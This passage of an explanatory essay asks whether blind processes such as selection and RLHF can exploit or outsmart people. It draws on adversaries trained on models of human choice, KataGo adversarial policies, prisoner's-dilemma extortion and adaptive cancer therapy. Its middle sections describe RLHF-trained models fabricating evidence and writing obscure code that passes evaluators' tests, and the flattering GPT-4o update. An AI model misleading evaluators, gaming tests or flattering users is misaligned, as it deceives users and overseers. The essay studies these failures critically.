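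All three adversaries changed what people did, but the loss condition clearly holds only in some cases. Anyone who sent the selfish trustee money in the last round lost all of it. It is less clear that people lost in the squares task. Picking the same square every time would earn exactly 25 smiley faces, whichever square it was, and picking at random would earn 25 on average. People who followed the adversary's lead may have earned no less. The fair trustee also relied on people's responses to repayment, but its goal was a result they could welcome, so it steered them without exploiting them.

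### What the model of human choice contributed

These adversaries all learned by playing against models of people rather than people themselves. Dezfouli and colleagues first gathered data from people doing the tasks without an adversary: 484 for the squares, 770 for the key-pressing task and 232 for the trust game. For each task they fitted a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict a person's next choice. They then froze this "learner model" and trained the adversary against it. For the squares, they compared adversaries after as many as 900,000 training steps, whereas their 157 test subjects made only about 16,000 choices in total.

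The learner model provided part of what intelligence would, the predictions needed for foresight. Training could discard a bad tactic before it was tried on a person, whereas every new orchid scent had to be tried on real wasps. The adversaries for the squares and the trust game also used the learner model during play. The model updated its summary after every choice, and the adversary used that summary to choose its next action.

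To work well, an adversary had to be trained against the kind of learner it would face. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple rule that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary steered Q-learners to the target on 73 per cent of trials, but the model of human choice on only 58 per cent. The adversary trained for humans steered Q-learners to the target on 55 per cent of trials.

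Still, the learner model's contribution was limited. It had at most ten units, and nobody labelled any of the choices it learned from as mistakes. The adversary had no description of a bias either, and found its tactics by trial and error against the model. Dezfouli and colleagues could in principle have trained the adversary directly on people, but they used a model because people are slow and the training needs many trials. The experiments therefore suggest that an optimiser needs some way to predict or sample people's responses, but not an explanation of them.

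The key-pressing adversary was the most like the orchid. It used only the trial number and a count of the shapes so far, so it could not adjust to the individual participant, just as a flower cannot adjust to a particular wasp. But Dezfouli and colleagues had developed it using a model of human behaviour and had chosen the goal of causing errors, so the optimiser only had to find where the errors were.

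Later work applied the same approach to groups. *Learning to Lie* (2025) fitted models of how people on trivia teams divided influence among themselves and an AI teammate, then tested an attack based on those models on 75 people in 25 groups.

### Training on human approval

Chatbot developers also replace human judgement with a model, because using people at every training step would be too slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a sample of answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore optimises only predicted approval, which is a proxy for the good answers the developers want.

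*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more correct or only better at convincing people. Earlier researchers had mostly studied misleading models by deliberately training or instructing them to mislead. Others had studied optimisers that raised a score without doing the intended task or deceiving anyone, such as a boat in a video game that circled endlessly to hit the same targets. The boat exploited a flaw in the scoring rule rather than an agent's bias.

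They used two tasks:

- **Questions about a long passage.** The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version trained on a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments. Another used a general reward model fitted to preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
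- **Programming problems.** The model wrote a program, and its reward depended on passing two simple tests. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run tests of their own.

The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 problems for each task. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the evaluators' judgements did:

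| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than tossing a coin when there are only two possible answers. The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not reduced their effort.

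Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which revealed its errors. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One fabricated passage of economic statistics completely persuaded an evaluator. The programming model began to write code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

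The researchers' design of the reward partly explains the programming result. In a pilot study, they had noticed that people relied on a few simple tests, and they built the reward to imitate this, so it included the evaluators' weakness from the start. But nobody asked for tangled code, and the researchers didn't use the evaluators' own tests in training. In the question task, the weakness in the reward came from the human judgements rather than from the researchers' design.

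The history condition is also supported by a comparison in which Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of apparent correctness. The models became more correct, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the cause was the reward for apparent correctness, not reinforcement learning as such. As with the adversaries of Dezfouli and colleagues, though, the history involved an imitation of people, and the optimiser never received the verdicts of the people it misled. Convincing errors persisted because they raised a score that imitated human judgement, and they misled the evaluators because the imitation was good enough.

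The size of the effect may depend on the conditions. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and three minutes is short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so careful readers could evidently tell right from wrong, but Wen and colleagues did not test how much extra time would have helped.

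### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

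OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

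The company then tested the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

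OpenAI did not intend its model to flatter users. Its published guidelines explicitly discourage flattery, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had trained and released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The training process optimised a mixture of scores, one of which rose when a user pressed a button, whatever the user's reason for pressing it.

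This looks like the biased judge described earlier, whose scores go up while the items it selects get no better. But the evidence is much weaker than in the study by Wen and colleagues. OpenAI published no experiment comparing the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, and no figures for how much more flattering the model had become. The flattery may also have had a different cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal, and according to Fortune, he believed that changes in their wording could have caused the flattery. OpenAI did rewrite the instructions to reduce the flattery, but that doesn't show that the instructions caused it, since an instruction can also suppress a tendency that came from training.

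If OpenAI's account is right, the history condition holds at two stages. During training, which is a blind process, tendencies that pleased users earned more reward. People at the company then chose which model to release. They could have corrected the effects of training, but they relied on the same kind of evidence from users. The first stage is also a case of feedback from a deployed model shaping its successor, which is relevant to Boudry's requirement that a deceiver have a stake.

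### Whether people prefer flattery, and what it costs them

OpenAI reported that users liked the update, but not whether they liked it because of the flattery. Experiments can test this by assigning people to a more or a less flattering chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two such studies, one using hypothetical conversations and the other live ones. In both, participants had more confidence in the flattering model's ability and integrity, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Differences between participants, such as how agreeable they were, did not significantly alter these effects. The flattering model also made people less willing to act for the good of others.

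A preference for flattery is not necessarily a bias, because some people may knowingly enjoy it. The extra trust is more likely to be one, because agreeing with a user does not make a model more reliable. If people take agreement as a sign of competence, they will make mistakes in a predictable direction.

People can see the flattery, at least when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots that differed in how much they flattered, and the average ratings were more than two standard deviations apart. In conversations about moral questions, for example, people gave the flattering bots 4.36 for uncritical agreement and the others 2.39. Flattery this strong differs from the orchid's scent, which works only as long as the wasp can't tell it from the real thing.

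Noticing flattery may not be much protection against it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. In its regression results, talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, while the more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect. The ordinary chatbot's effect did not differ significantly between people who had listed sycophancy as a drawback of AI before the task and people who had not. If narrowing the gap was an improvement, the sycophantic chatbot did not have to change its users' opinions to leave them worse off, because they missed a correction the ordinary chatbot would have provided. But moving towards the middle is an improvement only for people whose first opinion was too extreme.

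These experiments provide evidence about bias, gain and loss, but not about history, because the experimenters decided which chatbot would flatter. Stated intentions to return are also weaker evidence than actual use over months. OpenAI's first post suggests that intentions and later use can differ, since the company blamed its failure to account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

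### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

An optimiser can also exploit a machine, as long as the machine judges and chooses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and with enough search it plays far better than any human.

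Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned mainly from whether it won. It could also run KataGo's network on any position, and it used the output in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. On the board, it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained another adversary against the protected version.

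The new adversary let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to possible positions before each move, a strongly superhuman setting. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

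The same adversary lost to a team member who was a novice at Go. Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, so it did not win by being good at Go. Increasing its search beyond 600 visits did not help, so its advantage did not come from looking further ahead.

All five conditions hold. KataGo systematically misjudged rings of stones and lost to the adversary because of it, and training kept the adversary's strategy because it won. Wang and colleagues intended to find a weakness but didn't know what it would be. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, then learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Pelrine was intentionally exploiting a bias that the adversary had exploited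 only in the functional sense.

The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never met in training. Under the history condition these wins were luck, since the strategy existed only because it had worked against KataGo. Something similar can happen to people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) reports that image changes made with machine-learning models also influence how people classify the pictures, though far less than they influence machines. The changes weren't selected for their effect on people.

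KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the games it had lost. The old adversary then lost all 50 of its games against an updated network that used a small amount of search. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring of stones.

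Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More practice on known positions.** A new adversary won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, after using 6 per cent as much computing power in training as KataGo had.
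- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. A newly trained adversary then won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
- **A different kind of neural network.** A Go program built on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network still lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary using rings.

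The defences made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and they thought that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face the positions it misjudges. The simulated female birds in Enquist and colleagues' work similarly misjudged male appearances they had never encountered.

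Human players find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. It is unclear whether this is specific to Go programs of that period, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that such programs might be unusually vulnerable.

### Whether the product is intelligent

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that they show anything about non-intelligent exploiters. GPT-4o can discuss psychology, infer a user's mood from a few lines, and write the reply that user would like to read. When it flatters someone, the exploiter may be the model, which is intelligent even though the training process that produced it was not. Natural selection also produced con artists, but nobody would cite them as proof that a non-intelligent process can exploit people.

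The objection is correct about where the ability to mislead comes from. A system that could not write coherent arguments would never have misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators, no matter how much training it received. Cuckoos and orchids are therefore still better evidence of exploitation by mindless processes than any language model.

Unlike a trickster's fraud, a language model's misleading answer might not come from a plan. Wen and colleagues' models could already argue for wrong answers before RLHF. The training made those arguments more convincing to people, though nothing in the training procedure described people's weaknesses. After training, a model might represent its readers as people to mislead, or it might have acquired writing habits that happen to mislead them, as a person can pick up a confident tone from years of being praised for it.

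Wen and colleagues have some evidence on this, but not enough to decide it. They tried a probe, a detector that reads a network's internal activity. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code when it received a certain cue, but on Wen and colleagues' own model, the probe did little better than guessing. This could mean that the model contained no internal sign of deceit, or that the probe was set up to detect the wrong sign.

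The objection applies less to the other adversaries. The one that steered people's choices between squares was a three-layer network that had no information about anything outside the game, though it relied on predictions from a model of human choice. The Go adversary played like a beginner, though it could query its opponent's network. Both had some of the predictive ability that is part of intelligence, but no general understanding of their victims.

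The GPT-4o update also complicates the assumption that the training process as a whole was blind. People chose the reward signals, read the test results and decided to release the update. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but by its account their awareness of that risk neither caused the flattery nor prevented it.

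## Whether a blind process can outsmart a thinking opponent

Outsmarting an opponent means defeating it by modelling or anticipating what it will do. A striker who notices that a goalkeeper always dives left, and scores by shooting to the right, has outsmarted her, but one whose badly struck penalty bounces in off the post has not. The Go adversary outsmarted KataGo to some extent, since it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an orchid that fools a wasp has no model of the wasp.

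The orchid's scent could be called a kind of forecast, because it succeeds only if the next male wasp responds as earlier ones did. But an orchid can't change its scent when wasps begin to avoid it, whereas a striker who hears before the match that the goalkeeper has started diving right can change her shot at once. An opponent that anticipates can respond to a new move before losing to it, while a blind process can do so only by luck.

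### Orgel's second rule

The chemist Leslie Orgel's remark that evolution is cleverer than you are sounds like a claim that a blind process can outsmart people. Today in Science History's *Leslie Eleazer Orgel Quotes* takes it from a 2013 memoir of Orgel by Jack Dunitz and Gerald Joyce. Dennett says in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), as quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), that Francis Crick named it Orgel's second rule. Dennett applies it to biologists who dismiss a feature of an organism as bad design and later discover how well it works.

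Orgel's second rule could mean that selection finds solutions people miss, or that selection outwits people. Dennett's passage supports only the first meaning. A biologist who misjudges a design is not competing with it, and the design would be the same if no biologist had ever looked at it. Orgel's first rule, that a protein will evolve to improve a spontaneous process that is too slow or inefficient, is also about solutions.

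Plenty of evidence shows that blind processes find good solutions. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, quotes a Victorian critic who summed up Darwin's theory as the idea that one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. More recently, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used evolutionary algorithms and a similar search method to develop strategies for this much-studied game. The resulting strategies all won standard tournaments against more than 170 others, including the classic ones.

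Some of the solutions look cunning. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, evolved strategies for the same game in a population where successful strategies replace others. Some developed "handshakes", patterns of moves by which copies of a strategy recognise each other. A strategy that cooperates with its copies but not with intruders is hard to displace, whether or not anything in it represents why this works.

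To find out whether selection can also outwit people, we need cases in which a blind process and a thinking agent are actually opponents.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, but when the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before.

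Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player, X, can force an unequal division on the other, Y. X can choose a strategy that guarantees:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

Here s_X and s_Y are the players' average scores in a long game, P is the payoff when both defect, and χ is the extortion factor. With P = 1 and χ = 3, X's gain above 1 is always three times Y's gain above 1.

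X needs only four probabilities to do this, one for each possible result of the previous round. In the table below, a player's surplus is its payoff minus 1.

| Previous round | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's surplus | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

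Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but a shorter argument also shows why the strategy works. X's chance of cooperating next is one twenty-sixth of the middle number, plus 1 if X has just cooperated. The middle numbers are therefore proportional to the expected change in X's cooperation from one round to the next. X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game these changes average zero. The middle column must then average zero too, so s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1) however Y plays.

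Y can still affect both scores. If Y always defects, both players end up with 1. If Y cooperates at random half the time, Y averages 1.52 and X averages 2.56. If Y always cooperates, X defects in 4 out of every 11 rounds, so Y averages about 1.91 and X about 3.73. Always cooperating gives Y its highest possible score, so a player that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score will tend to end up doing that.

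Press and Dyson tested this by simulating a Y that took small steps towards a higher score while X played a fixed strategy with χ = 5. Every run they tried ended with Y cooperating fully and scoring 1.59, while X scored 3.94. They did not prove that this must always happen, but they proved that Y gains nothing from remembering more of the game than X does. There is a limit to how far X can usefully raise χ, because as χ increases, Y's best score falls towards 1 and Y loses its reason to cooperate.

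Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it improves its own score without considering its opponent's strategy. In Edge's discussion of the result, *On “Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent”* (2012), Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected that evolution requires a population, so this player adapts rather than evolves. The correction is fair, but the player still resembles gradient descent, and it loses this contest. If the opponent chose its strategy by predicting how the player would adapt, the opponent outsmarted a blind process. Press told Edge that people already fool evolution in laboratories by adjusting conditions so that the fittest microbe is the one that best serves the experimenter.

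But X does not need to think during the game. Press and Dyson say that, against an evolutionary player, X can set the strategy and leave it in place. A program that had found the same four probabilities by trial and error would do just as well. It would beat even an intelligent Y that cared only about its own score, though it would not have outsmarted Y.

The discovery came partly from a mindless search. Press had written a program to look for stable strategies, and it kept crashing at different points. He noticed that these points all lay on a plane, where a player's strategy has no effect on its own score. He showed this to Dyson, who sent him the general equations a day later. Sigmund and Nowak already knew of strategies that fix an opponent's score, but not of the wider family that includes extortion. People had to work out the general rule behind the individual examples the program found.

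### Refusing extortion

Y can refuse by defecting, which lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson think that refusing in the hope of better terms requires a "theory of mind", the ability to see that X has a strategy and might change it. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

A player can refuse extortion without understanding it. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that tit for tat and an extortioner end up defecting against each other, just as if tit for tat had refused the extortioner's terms. If the extortioner switches to a fairer strategy, tit for tat cooperates again.

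Shulman also describes a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin in which an extortionate strategy with χ = 2 won the second-highest number of matches but came second to last in total points. Always defecting won the most matches and scored the fewest points. Extortioners have a similar problem in an evolving population, because two extortioners who meet each get a payoff of only 1. *The Art of War* cites a finding by Adami and Hintze that strategies in this family are generally unstable under evolution, but can work if players can identify their opponents and treat them differently.

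Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested how people respond to extortion. They had 60 students from a first-year biology course each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, meaning they never aimed to score more than their opponent. The students did not know what they were playing against or how long the game would last.

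The stronger extortionate program, which used χ = 3, earned €0.192 per round, while its opponents earned about €0.13. The milder one earned €0.208 and also beat its opponents. But the two generous programs earned more, €0.235 and €0.237, because people cooperated with them in 68 per cent of rounds and with the extortioners in only 34 per cent. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. When a person cooperated 10 per cent less often, the stronger extortioner lost €0.029 per round and the person lost €0.011.

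Hilbe and colleagues doubted that people had only lacked time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, because people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, but they may not have recognised the extortion. People cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected, so a habit of reciprocating could have protected them, much as it protects players who use tit for tat.

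*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that longer games and knowledge of the opponent can both make extortion more successful, bringing results closer to Press and Dyson's prediction, although some people never became more cooperative. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that extortion by human players worked only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse.

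Refusing is meant to make the extortioner play more fairly, but it could not work on Hilbe and colleagues' programs, because their strategies were fixed.

### Chicken and the advantage of not thinking

The game of Chicken shows this advantage most clearly. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1.

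Let q be the chance that the other car goes straight. Swerving is worth −q on average, and going straight is worth (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q. Swerving is better whenever q is above 0.1. A driver who becomes convinced that the other car will go straight should therefore swerve and accept the loss of 1.

A human opponent has to create that conviction somehow, perhaps by visibly locking the steering wheel, and the other driver may suspect a trick. If the opponent is instead an empty truck with jammed steering, there is no one to suspect, threaten or bargain with. Some Cold War arguments for automatic nuclear retaliation relied on the same logic, because a threat is more credible if no one can reconsider it after the enemy has struck.

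The truck wins only because the other driver can see it and respond. If two jammed trucks meet, they crash. Such crashes also limit how far selection can spread stubbornness. Suppose drivers inherit their habits, meet at random and leave more offspring when their payoffs are higher. Stubborn drivers do better than the others while they make up less than 10 per cent of the population. Above that share they do worse, because they crash into each other too often. John Maynard Smith and George Price used a similar model, the Hawk-Dove game, in 1973 to explain why animals often hold back in fights.

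The driver is right to swerve to avoid the truck, and a driver with better judgement would have done the same, so the truck's win does not meet the bias condition for exploitation. The truck benefits from her rationality. If an animal's stubbornness spread because sensible rivals gave way, selection favoured it because their good judgement made it successful. A fixed extortioner likewise benefits from the rationality of an opponent that correctly works out that cooperating is its best option.

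It could still be a mistake to be the kind of person who always gives in. An extortioner that can change might have offered better terms if its victim had refused. A victim who never considers this will keep accepting bad deals, a bias the extortioner can exploit. Refusing has no such benefit against a fixed opponent. The people who refused to cooperate with Hilbe and colleagues' programs lost money without getting better terms, although this wasn't a mistake if they cared more about avoiding an unfair result than about the money.

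Refusal can also affect the process that produces stubborn opponents, even when it can't affect the opponent itself. If extortionate programs spread by copying whichever earns the most, each refusal lowers their earnings and leaves fewer copies for people to face later, without any program having to learn. But the person who refuses bears the whole loss, while everyone who might have met those later programs shares the benefit.

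### Fixed plans against evolving opponents

Bacteria can't think, but they often defeat treatments designed by people. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. About ten cells are then resistant before treatment starts. The drug kills the rest, the survivors multiply, and soon the drug has no effect.

The resistant cells already existed for reasons unrelated to the drug, so the bacteria did not have to anticipate it. The treatment fails because the plan stays the same while the bacterial population changes.

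A doctor who thinks ahead can do better with the same drugs. Suppose a second drug also fails against one cell in 100 million, and resistance to each drug arises independently. If the doctor waits for the first drug to fail before trying the second, the survivors may have grown back to a billion, and about ten of them will also resist the second drug. If the doctor gives both drugs at once, only one cell in 10¹⁶ resists both, so the chance that the infection contains such a cell is about one in ten million. Real bacteria can be harder to defeat, because they can acquire genes from each other and one change can protect against several drugs.

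In *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (2018), Staňková, Brown and colleagues make a similar argument about cancer, in which drug-resistant cells also spread under treatment. They describe treatment as a game in which only the physician can plan ahead, because cancer cells adapt only to conditions they have met. The physician also moves first, which makes it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a move knowing how the follower will respond.

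Staňková and colleagues argue that standard treatment of cancer that has spread wastes both advantages. Physicians typically give the highest dose a patient can tolerate and continue until the tumour grows again. Because each treatment is identical to the last, cells that adapt to one are also adapting to the next. By changing the drug only when the tumour grows, the physician becomes the follower. They compare the physician to a dog that runs straight at a squirrel and ends up following it to a tree, whereas a coyote heads for the tree first.

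A later paper, *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment*, uses a mathematical model to compare three kinds of physician. The first always gives the maximum dose, the second allows for how the tumour's size will respond, and the third also allows for the evolution of resistance. The third gets the best results with the lowest dose, and the first gets the worst results. This shows the value of foresight only within a model that assumes the physician knows how the tumour will evolve.

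### Adaptive therapy for prostate cancer

Robert Gatenby and his colleagues at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida have tried to treat patients by exploiting the tumour's lack of foresight. Resistance usually puts a cancer cell at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, for example by using energy to run the machinery that protects it, so sensitive cells tend to outcompete resistant ones. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues explain in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (2017) that continuous treatment removes this competition, so the resistant cells can multiply freely. In adaptive therapy, the physician stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive so that they can suppress the resistant ones.

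The model behind the treatment describes the growth of resistant cells roughly as follows:

dx_R/dt = r x_R [1 − (x_R + αx_S)/K]

Here x_R and x_S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, r is a growth rate, K is the number of cells the tumour can support, and α is how strongly each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones. Resistant cells decline when x_R + αx_S is greater than K. If K is 10,000 and there are few resistant cells, their decline requires more than 5,000 sensitive cells when α is 2, but only about 1,700 when α is 6. The researchers assumed a value of about 2 before the trial and later estimated 6 from the patients' data.

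The trial enrolled men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. They took abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of testosterone. Physicians monitored the tumour by measuring PSA, a blood protein whose level roughly tracks the tumour's size. Each patient stopped taking the drug when his PSA fell by more than half and started again when his PSA returned to its original level. In the 2017 interim report, scans showed the cancer progressing in one of 11 patients, compared with 14 of 16 similar patients who took the drug continuously.

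Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, reported longer-term results:

| | Adaptive therapy (17 patients) | Continuous therapy (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
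| Average dose, relative to continuous therapy | 54% | 100% |

These differences are large, but the trial was not randomised. The researchers found the comparison group by searching the hospital's records for eligible patients who had chosen standard treatment. The two groups had similar PSA levels and tumour grades, but men who choose an experimental schedule may differ in ways that records do not capture. The trial was also small and took place at a single hospital. The researchers estimated that adaptive therapy cut the risk of death by 59 per cent, but their data are compatible with a cut of anywhere from 17 to 80 per cent. Mistry criticised how they had analysed and reported the earlier results, and they replied in *Response to Mistry* (2021).

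*Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*, a review, reports that earlier trials found little or no difference between continuous hormone treatment and treatment that stopped and started on a set schedule. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the months of continuous treatment at the start of one such trial, which almost wiped out the sensitive cells in their simulations. This is plausible, but the simulations assume the theory that needs testing. The same problem affects their claim that every patient in the comparison group would have benefited from adaptive therapy, which comes from a model fitted to those patients.

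Adaptive therapy did not control most of the tumours indefinitely, but four of the 17 patients were still responding after 53 to 70 months. The researchers suspect that many of the others stayed on the drug too long because the trial required scans before treatment could stop. They say that larger trials must confirm their results. *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* also mentions ongoing or planned trials for ovarian cancer and melanoma.

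If the treatment works as intended, people have outsmarted a blind process. A machine could follow the rule for stopping and starting the drug, but the people who designed it predicted how the tumour would respond. During a break from the drug, resistant cells reproduce more slowly than the others, and selection can't preserve them for their future usefulness. A tumour that could plan would keep plenty of them in reserve for the next course.

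### Bluffs and unfamiliar moves

Selection can produce bluffs. Suppose a poker player bets 1 into a pot of 1. An opponent who calls risks 1 to win 2, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. Trial and selection among poker programs could settle on one that bluffs at about that rate because it loses less than its rivals, even if nothing in the program represents what its opponents believe.

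A player who bluffs on purpose needs some idea of what his opponent will think when he bets. He may decide to bluff, for example, because she has just lost a large pot and looks nervous. Natural selection has produced people who can do this, but selection itself can't single out an opponent and decide to mislead her.

A product of selection can also be ready for events it has never experienced. A young squirrel stores nuts before its first winter because earlier squirrels that did so survived theirs. But its lineage had been through many winters, and a lineage can be ready for something entirely new only by luck, as the ten resistant bacteria were. Such luck is common in large populations. Among a billion cells, a one-in-100-million accident has probably happened several times, so a doctor can't assume that bacteria will be unprepared for a drug just because they couldn't foresee it.

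Planners therefore need to know which variants already exist, and they can sometimes find out by testing. Staňková and colleagues suggest giving short courses of different drugs and measuring how far PSA falls after each. In one of their simulated examples, one drug reduces PSA from 1.0 to 0.5 and another from 1.0 to 0.7, so the physician can estimate how many cells respond to each. The tumour's response may be hard to interpret, but the tumour isn't trying to mislead the physician, whereas a human opponent who suspected a test might hide a strength or fake a weakness.

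## What intelligence adds to trial and selection

Intelligence adds foresight to trial and selection. A doctor can save a drug for later in a patient's treatment, while a tumour has no way to save resistant cells for the next course. Thinking agents can also test an option in a model before acting on it, follow a plan whose intermediate steps all leave them worse off, apply a lesson from one area to another, and often find solutions faster. Selection has a substitute for each of these abilities, though some are poor.

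### A design with 20 choices

Suppose a design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and works only if all of them are right. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a failed test rules out just one of them. Someone who tries them in random order without repeating any will need about 524,000 tests on average.

Now suppose each right choice improves the design by itself. A tester can start with any combination, change one choice at a time, and keep each change that helps. After scoring the starting design, the tester needs at most 20 more tests to find the right combination.

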